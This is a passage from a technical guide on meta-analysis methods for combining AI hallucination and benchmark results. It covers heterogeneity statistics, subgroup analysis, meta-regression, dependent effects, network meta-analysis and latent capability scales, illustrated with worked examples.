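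In Bayesian estimation, the analyst first chooses a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of tau is before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. The final interval averages over all values of tau instead of relying on one estimate, so it still accounts for uncertainty about tau when that estimate would be exactly zero.

The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that, as Higgins and colleagues note, even priors meant to contain little information can change the results substantially. The table shows this for the invented data with two priors, each the positive half of a bell curve. Under the narrow prior, tau has about a 95% probability of being below 1, and under the wide one it has the same probability of being below 2. The tau in the Bayesian rows is the median.

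| Method, five comparisons | Tau | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 0 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.85 |
| DerSimonian-Laird, uncorrected | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.39–0.97 |
| DerSimonian-Laird, corrected | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.31–1.25 |
| REML, uncorrected | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.38–1.01 |
| REML, corrected | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.31–1.24 |
| Bayesian, narrow prior | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.35–1.07 |
| Bayesian, wide prior | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.31–1.22 |

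With five comparisons, the choice of prior makes a modest difference. With only A and B, the narrow prior gives an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.99, and the wide prior gives roughly 0.16 to 1.6. Both are more useful than 0.04 to 6.3, but whether the mitigation appears to work now depends on which prior is used.

For very small meta-analyses, Röver and colleagues suggest using Bayesian methods and outside evidence on the likely size of tau. Medical analysts can take that evidence from thousands of earlier reviews. Analysts of hallucination benchmarks have far fewer, so they should report results under several priors for tau.

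### Three tasks, pooled in 2026

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, November 2026) shows what the modified correction does to real results. The study covers models that return choices and scores directly instead of writing text. Developers use these models as cheap judges. One test measured whether the order of two texts affects which one the judge prefers, using 1,500 pairs for each of three tasks.

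For a model called Jev, putting a text first instead of second lowered its probability of being chosen on every task:

| Task | Effect of coming first (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | −2.25 | −2.98 to −1.52 |
| Helpfulness | −2.27 | −2.90 to −1.65 |
| Summaries | −6.11 | −6.95 to −5.26 |
| Pooled | −3.53 | −9.03 to 1.97 |

The intervals for the three individual tasks all exclude zero, but the pooled interval includes it. Agrawal and Mamidi used REML to estimate tau at about 2.2 points, and they computed the pooled interval with a *t* multiplier, which is 4.30 for three tasks. A multiplier of 1.96 would have given a pooled interval of about −6.0 to −1.0.

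The wide interval means that three tasks are too few to estimate precisely the average effect of order over other tasks of this kind. It is no reason to doubt that order affects Jev's choices on these three. Of the 45 effects that Agrawal and Mamidi pooled, only one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests: the effect on Jev of claims that earlier readers had liked a text, which was between 12.7 and 13.7 points on all three tasks.

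Agrawal and Mamidi write that their pooling summarizes only the three tasks in the study. Their interval is too wide for that purpose because it includes uncertainty about tasks they did not test. The plain mean of the three effects is −3.5 points, and if these are the only tasks of interest, its interval is about −4.0 to −3.1.

### When the common-effect model is the better choice

The same reasoning applies whenever the benchmarks being combined are the only ones that matter. Suppose a company approves a mitigation based only on five fixed internal tests. Repeating the evaluation might change the questions and answers but not the set of tests, so differences between tests add no uncertainty to their average. The common-effect interval is therefore the relevant one. It remains valid even if the true effects differ, as long as readers interpret the result as a weighted average for those five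 tests.

Brini and Leung accept that a common-effect analysis applies to the included studies, but think it is rarely appropriate. They consider it justified, for example, in a trial where several hospitals follow an identical protocol. The nearest equivalent in hallucination research would be several teams running the same benchmark on the same model with the same judge.

The common-effect average gives comparison C more than half of the weight only because C has the most precise result, but the company may care about all five tests equally. Weighting the five log odds ratios equally gives an odds ratio of 0.61, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 in the common-effect analysis.

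The common-effect model can also test whether a mitigation has any effect. If it had none in any of the five comparisons, the true effect would be zero in all of them, and the common-effect assumption would hold. An average more than four standard errors from zero, as in the example, is therefore strong evidence of an effect in at least one comparison. Higgins and colleagues caution that the test can miss effects that vary around zero, for example when a mitigation helps on some benchmarks and does equal harm on others.

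Most published reviews assess whether a mitigation is likely to work beyond the benchmarks researchers have already tried. For this purpose, the random-effects model with REML and the modified correction is a sensible default, with the uncorrected interval reported beside it.

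## Measuring and explaining disagreement between benchmarks

The five invented comparisons have a pooled odds ratio of 0.62, but their individual results vary widely. Comparison D had an odds ratio of 0.30, a large benefit, while comparison E had an odds ratio of 1.22, a slight harm. Analysts describe this disagreement, called heterogeneity, with four statistics.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Formula | Invented data |
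|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Could chance alone explain the differences? | Σ*w*(*y* − common-effect average)² | 33.2 |
| I-squared | What share of the observed variation is real? | (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q* | 88% |
| Tau | How far do true effects typically lie from their average? | Square root of the estimated *τ*² | 0.48 |
| 95% prediction interval | Where is the true effect of a new, similar comparison likely to lie? | *μ* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²) | 0.11 to 3.36 |

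As before, *k* is the number of comparisons, *w* is one divided by the sampling variance, *μ* is the random-effects average and SE is its standard error. The last row gives odds ratios, but the calculation uses their logarithms.

### The Q test

If all five true effects were equal, *Q* would follow a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. A value of 33.2 or more would then occur about one time in a million, so chance is not a credible explanation for the differences.

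People often mistake a non-significant result for agreement. If the five benchmarks had a tenth as many questions and the same true effects, *Q* would average about 7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.14, so the test would usually miss differences of the same size. The test can also miss real differences when there are few comparisons. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites summaries of Cochrane's library in which the median number of studies per meta-analysis was between 3 and 7. To miss fewer real differences, some analysts use a p-value threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05. With many large benchmarks, however, the test can detect differences too small to matter.

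### I-squared and the size of the benchmarks

In the example, I-squared is (33.2 − 4)/33.2, or 88%, so most of the variation between the five results is real. As Brini and Leung point out, a high I-squared is compatible with effects that are all large and beneficial, and also with effects that range from benefit to harm. It therefore doesn't show that the results disagree badly, although many readers think it does.

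Suppose five other benchmarks each have about 12,000 questions, and the true odds ratios for some mitigation lie mostly between 0.51 and 0.70. The mitigation would help by a similar amount on all five, but I-squared would again be about 88% because tests of that size leave very little chance error.

The next table keeps the true effects of the invented comparisons fixed and changes only the number of questions.

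| Questions per benchmark | Typical Q | I-squared | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 7 | 42% | 0.48 |
| As in the example | 33 | 88% | 0.48 |
| Ten times as many | 296 | 99% | 0.48 |

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed that I-squared can rise with trial size even when the true variation stays constant (*Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*). They took a meta-analysis of 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks and simulated it with larger trials, keeping the true variation the same. I-squared rose from 19% to 85% with trials 16 times as large, and to 96% with trials 64 times as large.

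I-squared doesn't measure whether benchmarks disagree enough to matter in practice. Deeks and colleagues offer rough bands, such as 75% to 100% for "considerable" heterogeneity, but warn that thresholds can mislead. Brini and Leung would drop such labels. Dropping them suits hallucination benchmarks better, because a benchmark may have a hundred questions or many thousands, and I-squared depends partly on how many questions the included benchmarks have.

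### Tau and the prediction interval

Tau does not grow with the size of the benchmarks, but a tau of 0.48 on the log odds scale is hard for most readers to interpret. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend exponentiating tau when the effects are ratios, which here gives 1.61. If the estimates are right and the true log odds ratios are normally distributed, about two-thirds of the true odds ratios lie between 0.38 (0.62/1.61) and 1.00 (0.62 × 1.61), and about one in six are above 1, where the mitigation does harm.

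Rücker and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how much variation would matter. In their example, a reviewer who considers odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 too different to combine would set a limit of 0.22 for tau. The estimated tau for the invented comparisons is more than twice that limit. Reviewers often mistakenly treat an estimated tau as exact, but the interval for this one runs from 0.27 to 1.62.

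The prediction interval combines tau with the uncertainty of the average. Higgins and colleagues proposed a *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 3 here and gives a multiplier of 3.18:

−0.479 ± 3.18 × √(0.229 + 0.053) = −2.17 to 1.21

As odds ratios, the limits are 0.11 and 3.36. On a new benchmark with a baseline hallucination rate of 40%, the mitigation could plausibly lower the rate to 7% or raise it to 69%.

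This prediction interval describes the true effect on a new benchmark, while the confidence interval describes only the average effect. Readers often confuse the two. With enough comparisons, the confidence interval would shrink almost to a point. If the average and tau stayed the same, the prediction interval would shrink only to about 0.24 to 1.58, because the true effects would still differ. The new benchmark's measured result would vary more than its true effect because it also includes chance error.

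The choice of three degrees of freedom is partly a convention. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in tau. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) finds no convincing theoretical basis for it. The current Cochrane formula uses *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which would give an interval of 0.14 to 2.71. Some software uses a normal distribution, which would give 0.22 to 1.75. All three intervals include both a large benefit and real harm, but reviewers should still report which formula they used.

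Mátrai and colleagues also point out that a 95% prediction interval contains 95% of future true effects only on average over many meta-analyses, though it is often read as doing so in each one. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals covered nearly all the true effects, and the average was right only because some covered far fewer. Deeks and colleagues suggest reporting the interval when there are at least about five studies and no sign that small studies give different results from large ones. Brini and Leung prefer at least ten studies, or a method based on repeated simulation when there are fewer.

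### Subgroups and the average that hid them

Once the spread is known, researchers can look for its causes with subgroup analysis, which pools the comparisons within each group and tests whether the group averages differ. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a worked example, although it measures accuracy rather than hallucination.

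GPT-5.2 attempted 60 tasks, 12 in each of five sciences. In each task, it had to work out hidden quantities from measurements and then apply a known law, for instance to predict when a cooling object would reach a certain temperature. It attempted each task 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten examples in the prompt, with new numbers each time. The examples followed the correct law but showed only inputs and answers.

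Jang and colleagues then treated each task as a study and pooled the 12 tasks in each science with the DerSimonian-Laird method. The table shows the three sciences for which they report a pooled figure, with standard errors calculated from their published intervals and p-value.

| Science | Accuracy without examples | With examples | Pooled change (points) | Standard error | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
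| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −12.8 | 3.2 | 91% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −5.3 | 4.5 | 95% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.1 | 6.2 | 95% |

With examples, accuracy fell substantially in economics, rose by a similar amount in geoscience, and barely changed in physics and biology. The loss and the gain both appeared again in tests of three other models. Over all 60 tasks, accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 71.8%, so a reader who saw just the grand mean might have concluded that examples make almost no difference.

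The subgroup test applies the *Q* formula to the group averages. For these three sciences, *Q* is 14.1 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.001), which is strong evidence that the effect of examples differs between sciences. The common shortcut of comparing significance does not test whether two sciences differ. The change is significant in economics and not in chemistry, but the gap between them is 7.5 points with a standard error of 5.5, so it could easily be chance.

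Grouping the tasks by science also leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, since I-squared is still above 90% within each group. In geoscience, the change ranged from −24 points on a rock-dating task to +74 on one about settling sediment. Working back from the published interval gives a tau of roughly 20 points and a prediction interval from about −35 to +61. The average gain in geoscience is therefore a poor predictor of the change on a new geoscience task.

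Jang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a change of strategy. In every science, examples made the model less likely to derive its answer from the relevant law and more likely to fit a pattern to the numbers. Its derivations had been right 88% of the time in economics but only 54% of the time in geoscience, so it gave up a better method in economics. A reviewer could not have found this explanation from the accuracy figures alone.

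### Meta-regression

Meta-regression extends subgroup analysis to numerical characteristics, such as the starting rate, and in principle to several characteristics at once. The random-effects model gains a term:

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *u* + *e*

Here *x* is a characteristic of the comparison, *u* is the real variation that *x* does not explain, and *e* is chance error. Suppose *x* is 1 if the model may abstain and 0 if it must answer. If *β*₀ is −0.3 and *β*₁ is −0.4, the average odds ratio is 0.74 where the model must answer and 0.50 where it may abstain. Comparing tau-squared with and without *x* shows how much of the real variation the characteristic accounts for:

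*R*² = 1 − (*τ*² with *x*) / (*τ*² without *x*)

As a rule of thumb, meta-regression needs ten comparisons per explanatory variable, and Deeks and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than ten studies. Even ten can be too few if the characteristic is unevenly spread, as when only two of twenty comparisons allow abstention. A characteristic with several categories counts as more than one variable, so three types of judge, for example, require two variables.

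With few comparisons, a reviewer can too easily find an explanation that fits the results. Five comparisons can be split into two groups in 15 ways, and a reviewer who records enough details about each benchmark will probably find a detail that separates the good results from the bad. Reviewers should therefore choose which variables to test before they see the results. The table lists five variables that suit hallucination benchmarks.

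| Variable | How to record it | Why the effect might depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of hallucination | False, or unsupported by a given source | Supplying facts may not make a model more faithful to a document |
| Starting rate | Log odds of hallucination at baseline | The few errors of a reliable model may be the hardest to remove |
| Model generation | Release period, in bands set beforehand | A newer model may already know what retrieval would supply |
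| Judge | Person, classifier or language model | Some judges may miss false claims that carry a plausible citation |
| Abstention | Allowed or not, in both runs | Some mitigations work mainly by making the model decline |

Using all five characteristics would take at least 60 comparisons, because type of judge has three categories and so needs two variables. It would also make false positives more likely, since five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result when no characteristic matters. Most reviews should pick one or two variables and label anything else as exploratory.

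Some of these variables also tend to change together. If most tests of newer models use a language model as judge and most tests of older ones use a classifier, a regression can't reliably separate the effect of the model from that of the judge. Differences within a study are more reliable. Testing one mitigation on the same model and questions, with and without abstention allowed, provides better evidence about abstention than a regression across twenty papers.

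### Why the starting rate needs special treatment

The starting rate is the most obvious explanatory variable because every comparison reports it, but it is also part of the effect size. The log odds ratio is the log odds with the mitigation minus the log odds at baseline, so any chance error in the baseline enters both the explanatory variable and the effect size, with opposite signs.

Suppose a mitigation halves the odds of hallucination on every benchmark, and the true baseline rate on one of them is 30%. The true rate with the mitigation is then 17.6%. If the measured baseline is 36% by chance, the odds ratio appears to be 0.38, and if it is 24%, the odds ratio appears to be 0.68. Plotting such results together makes the mitigation seem to work better where models hallucinate more, although its true effect is the same everywhere.

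If the errors in the two runs are independent, the false slope is about −*v*/(*v* + *b*), where *v* is the sampling variance of the baseline log odds and *b* is the variance of the true baseline log odds across benchmarks. With 100 questions per benchmark and true rates mostly between 19% and 44%, the slope is about −0.35. The slope nearly disappears if the benchmarks are large and their true rates range from a few percent to 80%. Running both versions on the same questions also reduces the bias.

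Chance error is far too small to have produced the changes of 13 to 16 points in Jang and colleagues' results, even though the results resemble this pattern. The science with the highest starting accuracy lost the most and the one with the lowest gained the most, but each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a chance error of at most about two points.

Medical statisticians correct the bias by modelling the error in the measured baseline risk, which is the risk without treatment. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study-Level Covariates in Meta-Analysis* relates the true risk with treatment to the true baseline risk, and treats the observed control rate as an imperfect measurement of that baseline risk. On the log odds scale, a slope of 1 means that the treatment effect does not depend on the baseline risk. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* compares several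 such corrections. A reviewer who cannot use one should at least avoid drawing conclusions from a simple plot of effect against observed control rate.

### A meta-regression of 126 software agents

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to AI agents that fix bugs. The data were 64,380 attempts at programming issues by 126 agent configurations. Each configuration paired a language model with one of 43 frameworks, the software that gives the model its tools and workflow. Ma and colleagues treated each configuration as a study. Its effect size was a rank correlation between a feature of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of turns it took, and success in fixing the issue.

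The table shows two of the 13 numerical features for the 119 configurations with enough successes and failures. The last two columns give *R*² from separate meta-regressions.

| Feature | Success goes with lower values | Success goes with higher values | I-squared | Explained by framework | Explained by model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 | 91% | 64% | 10% |
| Error rate | 47 | 48 | 69% | 36% | 26% |

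I-squared is higher for attempt length than for error rate, even though the configurations agree more about length. Shorter attempts were associated with success in nearly all configurations, which differed mainly in the strength of the association. For error rate, the configurations split evenly over the direction. Ma and colleagues use I-squared thresholds to class attempt length as "configuration-specific" and error rate as only "moderate", though they also report how many configurations went in each direction. Those counts alone don't show that the configurations differ on error rate, because chance would also produce an even split if error rate were unrelated to success in every configuration. The I-squared of 69% for error rate makes real differences likely.

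The 64% for framework is hard to interpret on its own, because a regression with 43 categories and 119 configurations can fit almost anything. Ma and colleagues checked this by shuffling the framework labels at random 2,000 times. The shuffled labels still explained 33% of the variation on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of twenty. The result for number of turns is well above 45%, but the 36% for error rate is below it. Only seven of the 13 features passed the test. For the other six, the disagreement between configurations is real, but the test does not show that framework explains it. This check is worth repeating in any meta-regression with many categories.

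Even the seven results that passed are associations. Nobody assigned models to frameworks at random, and 36 frameworks appeared with only one model family, so the effects of framework and model family are hard to separate. Frameworks also differ in their prompts and tools, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that differences in task difficulty could account for some of the reversals in direction. The same limits apply to a regression of hallucination results on judge type or model generation.

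Only an experiment can show whether changing a characteristic changes the outcome. Ma and colleagues ran a small one that made an agent search for the faulty code again after an error. The agent solved three of 14 tasks instead of two, a difference far too small to show whether searching again helped.

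## Results that share models, questions or baselines

Many of the agent configurations that Ma and colleagues treated as separate studies shared a framework or a language model. Hallucination results overlap in similar ways. One paper may test a mitigation on six benchmarks, and many papers reuse TruthfulQA's 817 questions. A team that tries retrieval, a new prompt and further training often measures all three against the same baseline run. The standard random-effects formulas assume independent comparisons, so they count some of the evidence more than once when results overlap.

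*Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) distinguishes dependence between chance errors from dependence between true effects. Many papers have both. If a baseline run contains, by chance, unusually many hallucinations, every mitigation measured against it looks better than it is, so the chance errors are correlated. The true effects in one paper also tend to be similar, because the team used the same prompts, model and judge throughout.

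### What the overlap costs

Suppose a paper reports *k* log odds ratios, each with sampling variance *v*, and the chance errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

Var(average) = (*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If four effects each have a variance of 0.04 and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their mean is 0.01 × 3.4 = 0.034, so the standard error is 0.18. An analyst who treats the four as independent gets a standard error of 0.10. The table shows results for other correlations.

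| Correlation | Standard error of the average | Equivalent number of independent effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible if, for example, four judges score the same outputs. The correlation is usually lower between results for different mitigations that share a baseline run. The covariance of their log odds ratios is the variance from the baseline, 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the two baseline counts. If all the runs have similar counts, this is half the variance of each log odds ratio, so the correlation is 0.5.

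In the prescription study by Liu and colleagues, the baseline contributes only 0.03 of the total variance of 0.135, so a second, equally effective mitigation measured against the same baseline would have a correlation of about 0.22 with the first. (Both figures ignore the extra correlation from using the same prescriptions in every run.)

A shared baseline makes the average effect of several mitigations less certain but the differences between their effects more certain. An unlucky baseline run changes all the effects by the same amount, so its error cancels when the analyst subtracts one effect from another.

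### One comparison per paper

The simplest remedy is to keep one comparison from each paper, chosen by a rule that the reviewer fixes in advance. For example, *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching. If a study has several control groups, it uses the one whose lessons were most like those of the group with AI. A reviewer of hallucination tests could keep each paper's largest benchmark, or average the paper's comparisons and calculate the variance with the formula above.

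In the example with a correlation of 0.8, dropping three of the four effects raises the standard error only from 0.18 to 0.20. Losing information about why effects vary is more serious. A paper that tests one mitigation on five benchmarks, with the same model and judge, provides some of the best evidence on whether the effect depends on the benchmark, and keeping only one of its results discards that evidence.

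### The three-level model

A three-level model keeps every comparison and splits the real variation into two parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *u*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the observed effect for comparison *i* in paper *j*, and *μ* is the average effect. *u*ⱼ is the difference between the paper's average and *μ*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the difference between the comparison's true effect and its paper's average, and *e*ᵢⱼ is chance error. The analyst estimates one variance for *u* (between papers) and one for *w* (within papers), usually with REML.

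*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) applied this model to 195 accuracy figures from 20 studies of programs that classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Each study contributed between 2 and 39 figures. The mean accuracy was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.85. On the transformed scale used for the analysis, the variance was 0.020 between studies and 0.008 within them, or about 71% and 29% of the total.

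Treating the 195 figures as independent would have given an interval of only 0.78 to 0.82, by a rough calculation from those variances. The precision of the average depends mainly on the 20 studies rather than the 195 figures, so a study adds little precision by reporting 39 results instead of two. The same variances give a prediction interval of about 0.47 to 0.99 for a new program in a new study, so any one result could be far from the mean of 0.80.

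The split also helps locate the causes of variation. Algorithm type can differ within a study, and neural networks were more accurate than older methods. Tweet language and the number of categories mostly differ between studies. In a model with all three characteristics, Rohde and colleagues explained 34% of the variance between studies and 23% of the variance within them. Their review illustrates the method but is not evidence about current systems, because it covers no large language models and pools raw accuracies instead of comparisons with a baseline.

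The standard three-level model assumes that chance errors within each study are independent, as Cheung (2019) points out in *A Guide to Conducting a Meta-Analysis with Non-Independent Effect Sizes*. Shared test questions probably violate that assumption in the tweet studies, but chance error there was tiny compared with the real variation. The violation matters more when each benchmark has a few hundred questions and the results share a baseline.

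Analysts can account for this overlap by giving the model the covariances as well as the variances. For a shared baseline, they can calculate the covariances from the counts. If the counts are missing, they can assume a correlation and vary it, as Strohmaier and colleagues did for 74 effects from 37 studies. Strohmaier and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.7 between measurements on the same group of students. When they tried values from 0 to 0.9, along with other values for repeated measurements over time, the average effect stayed between 0.516 and 0.536 standard deviations.

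### Benchmarks and models that recur across papers

The three-level model treats papers as independent of one another, which is wrong if many of them use the same benchmark or base model. Benchmarks do not sit inside papers in the way that comparisons do, since one paper can use several benchmarks and one benchmark can appear in many papers. Statisticians call such factors crossed, and the analyst gives each its own random effect:

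*y* = *μ* + paper + benchmark + model + *w* + *e*

Suppose ten papers each test a mitigation on the same three benchmarks. The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 between papers and 0.3 between benchmarks, and chance error is negligible. An analysis that includes only the paper effect gives a standard error of √(0.04/10), or 0.06, because the shared benchmarks shift all ten papers' averages by the same amount and so don't add to the spread between them. Adding the benchmark effect raises the standard error to √(0.04/10 + 0.09/3), or 0.18.

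More papers on those three benchmarks could never reduce the standard error below 0.17, but more benchmarks could. (If only these three matter, the smaller standard error is correct.)

Three benchmarks are too few to estimate the variance between benchmarks well. A reviewer with a small collection can at least remove each benchmark and each base model, one at a time, and see how much the average changes.

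### Robust variance estimation

Hedges, Tipton and Johnson proposed a method that needs no knowledge of the correlations in *Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates* (2010). The analyst averages the comparisons with any reasonable weights, then estimates the standard error from the scatter of the papers around the average:

SE(robust) = √( Σ over papers (Σ within paper *w*(*y* − *μ*))² ) / Σ*w*

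In this formula, *w* is the weight of a comparison. The formula works like the clustered standard error for questions about one passage, with papers in place of passages. If a paper's results are all too high, the formula adds their deviations before squaring them, so it accounts for the correlation automatically.

Suppose five papers have four comparisons each, all with equal weight, and the papers' average log odds ratios are −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, −1.2 and +0.2. The overall average is −0.5 and the robust standard error is 0.23. The standard error would still be 0.23 if each paper had 40 comparisons and the same average.

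This standard error is unreliable with only five papers, because the average lies closer to the papers' results than the true value does. The original correction multiplies the variance by *m*/(*m* − *p*), where *m* is the number of papers and *p* is the number of coefficients, and uses a *t* distribution with *m* − *p* degrees of freedom. In the example, the standard error rises to 0.25 and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.23.

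That correction is often inadequate for meta-regression. Tipton developed a better one in *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015), which adjusts each paper's deviations for that paper's influence on the estimate. It also calculates separate degrees of freedom for each coefficient, which are lower when a few papers provide most of the information. In *robumeta*, a guide to their free software, Fisher and Tipton (2015) recommend this correction for every analysis and report that it is valid when the degrees of freedom exceed four. For an average of equally weighted papers, the degrees of freedom are the number of papers minus one, so a reviewer needs at least six papers, and more if their weights are unequal.

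The analyst still has to assume a correlation to set the weights, and the software's default is 0.8. A wrong guess makes the average less precise but does not invalidate the standard error.

Robust variance estimation alone reveals little about how effects vary within and between papers. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021), in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, therefore combine it with a multilevel model that has correlated chance errors. They use the model to describe the variation and set the weights, and calculate robust standard errors in case the model is wrong. This is a good default for hallucination results from a dozen or more papers. It still assumes that separate papers are independent, so if most of them use TruthfulQA, the analyst also needs to include a benchmark effect in the model.

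### Mitigations never tested against each other

Papers usually compare a mitigation with no mitigation, but a developer may have to choose between two mitigations. Suppose that nobody has tested retrieval against a prompt that tells the model to check its answer, but that separate sets of tests have compared each with the unaided model. The pooled log odds ratio is −0.8 for retrieval, with a standard error of 0.20, and −0.5 for the prompt, with a standard error of 0.25.

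Each effect is a difference from the baseline log odds, so subtracting one from the other removes the baseline:

retrieval vs prompt = −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3

The sets of tests are independent, so the variances add:

SE = √(0.20² + 0.25²) = 0.32

The odds ratio between the two mitigations is 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.39. Each mitigation clearly reduces hallucination, but the evidence is too weak to show which is better. If one team had tested both against the same baseline run, it would be better to compare the two mitigated runs directly, which would usually give a narrower interval.

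Bucher and colleagues introduced this method in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997). They warned against comparing the treated groups from different trials while ignoring the control groups. Comparing raw hallucination rates from different benchmarks has the same flaw.

Even the better method can mislead. Bucher and colleagues' own example compared two drug regimens for preventing a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37, a large advantage for one regimen, while trials that compared the two directly gave a risk ratio of 0.64. Part of the gap may come from the different measures, and chance could explain the rest (p = 0.11), but they still advised researchers to seek direct comparisons.

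### Network meta-analysis

Network meta-analysis extends this subtraction to any number of mitigations, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all. Five mitigations and a baseline form 15 pairs, but the analyst only needs to estimate each mitigation's effect relative to the baseline and can get the other ten effects by subtraction. When a pair has both direct and indirect evidence, the analyst combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the more precise one.

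All of this depends on an assumption called transitivity. In *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) define it as meaning that the sets of studies are similar, on average, in every important factor that could change the effects. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (2024) describes a stricter version, which requires trials to be alike in all respects except the treatments. Hallucination benchmarks might meet the milder condition but could never meet the stricter one.

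Suppose retrieval and the self-checking prompt are equally effective, each with a log odds ratio of −0.8 on obscure facts and −0.5 on popular misconceptions. If researchers tested retrieval only on obscure facts and the prompt only on misconceptions, the indirect comparison would again give −0.3, entirely because of the choice of questions. A reviewer should therefore tabulate the question type, model generation, judge and abstention rules for each set of tests before making an indirect comparison.

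Chaimani and colleagues also require that every participant could have received any of the treatments. Some altered decoding methods need access to a model's internal calculations, which outsiders lack for closed models such as GPT-5. A network fails this requirement if it links those methods, tested on small open models, to web search, tested on closed models.

When a comparison has both direct and indirect evidence, checking whether the two estimates agree is a partial test of transitivity. Suppose another team tests retrieval against the prompt and gets a log odds ratio of +0.3 in the prompt's favour, with a standard error of 0.30. The direct and indirect estimates differ by 0.6, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.30² + 0.32²), or 0.44. The interval for the difference runs from −0.26 to 1.46 and includes zero, so the disagreement is not significant even though the two estimates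 favour different mitigations. The combined odds ratio is 1.02, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.57.

Node-splitting repeats this check for each pair with direct evidence and takes the indirect estimate from the rest of the network. Chaimani and colleagues caution that such tests have low power, so reviewers should see whether the interval includes disagreements large enough to matter. Here the direct odds ratio could be four times the indirect one, a difference that would matter. If every paper compares one mitigation with the baseline, the check is impossible because no pair has both direct and indirect evidence.

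### One scale for models and benchmarks

Latent-scale methods link results in another way. They estimate a hidden ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, then use both to predict every score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out as

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

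Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The function *σ* turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The capability estimates of two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models connect their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

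A network meta-analysis estimates the effects of mitigations, while a latent scale ranks models. The latent scale assumes that one number captures a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. Their equation predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images.

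The assumption is harder to defend for hallucination. If *α* is positive, the model with the higher capability must do better on every benchmark. GPT-5 hallucinated more than Claude Haiku 4.5 on AA-Omniscience and less on HalluHard, so no pair of capabilities can reproduce both results. The method treats the reversal as error and estimates capabilities that compromise between the two results. It would do the same for a mitigation that reduces hallucination on one benchmark and increases it on another.

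Tests on wider collections of benchmarks partly support the assumption. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version to separate data and ranked 74 models much as Epoch did, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Some agreement would be expected anyway, because newer models beat older ones on most tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that one underlying factor accounted for about three-quarters of the variation shared by 12 benchmarks across 96 model configurations. Release date alone explained half of the variation in that factor.

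Zhu then predicted each model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. With the linear methods that fitted best, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one, but with tree-based methods one factor did better. A single scale therefore summarizes general progress reasonably well, but it can miss differences in what models are good at.

### Why rankings need intervals

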